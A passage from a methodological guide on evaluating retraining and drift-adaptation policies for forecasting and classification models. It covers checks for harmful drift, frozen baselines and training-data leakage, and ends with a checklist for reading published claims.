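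A replay should score a foundation model only on data from after the model's release, because it may have seen earlier data in training. Delaying the true values during the replay doesn't remove that exposure. *fev-bench* (2025), a benchmark for such models, relies on developers to report any overlap between their training data and the test data. An unusually low error doesn't prove that a model has seen the data, since the series may be smooth.

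### Checking that a dataset contains harmful drift

A replay can't distinguish between policies if nothing in the data makes the frozen model worse. Dasari required each real dataset to pass three checks: the model could learn the task, the data changed over time, and the change reduced accuracy in at least three separately built streams. Three of the five candidates failed:

- In a set of 590,000 card payments, 190 of 428 inputs changed significantly, but the fraud model didn't get consistently worse. ADWIN still spent its whole budget on false alarms in 51 of 54 calibration runs, because fraud was so rare that the errors were very erratic.
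- The records of the Kelmarsh wind farm had too few usable years that were far enough apart. Six ways of defining the task all failed.
- In pump sensor data, the model was more than 99.9% accurate both before and after artificial drift, so no policy could improve on another.

The same checks work for forecasting with small adjustments. Before the suspected change, the forecaster should beat the naive and seasonal naive forecasts. Afterwards, a frozen copy should do clearly worse than a recently retrained one, and this should hold for several freeze dates. A rise in the frozen copy's error doesn't by itself show that the model is outdated, because the series may just have become noisier. A fall in error doesn't show that the model is still up to date either. In the taxi data, the error fell when demand declined.

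The frozen model also has to be well trained, or poor training can look like drift. Fentazi and colleagues trained PatchTST on electricity use in two ways, with the same data split. When frozen, one version had an MSE of 119.6 and the other had 4.76. Almost any adaptation would seem to help if it were compared with the first version.

Testing only on datasets with harmful drift favours policies that retrain often. The test should therefore also include stable periods, when a policy can usually do no better than avoid unnecessary retraining. If the history contains no harmful change, an operator can insert an artificial one of known size. This shows how a policy would respond, but not how often it would need to respond.

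### A checklist for reading claims

- Does the result concern forecasting or classification, and did the drift occur naturally or did someone insert it?
- At time t, do updates use complete forecasts only up to t − H? If the paper doesn't state a rule, check the code. Results with an extra delay are a good sign.
- Does the same table include a frozen model, the naive and seasonal naive forecasts, and a schedule with as many retrainings as the new policy?
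- Would a different forecaster do better frozen than the paper's forecaster does with adaptation?
- How much data did the frozen model learn from? If it saw only the first fifth of the series, part of the gain comes from having more data.
- Does the old model stay in service during training and deployment, and does the paper report the number of retrainings and the computing time?
- Did the researchers tune the thresholds on earlier data, and did the competing policies get the same care?
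- How large is the gain on each dataset? An average can depend on one series with huge errors, and a rank doesn't show whether the lead is 20% or 0.2%.
- Do the error bars allow for autocorrelated errors? Fentazi and colleagues resample the differences in loss between two methods in blocks twice as long as the season. Several random seeds on one dataset are no substitute for several datasets.
- Does the error measure suit the decision, and would the ranking survive a change from squared to relative error?
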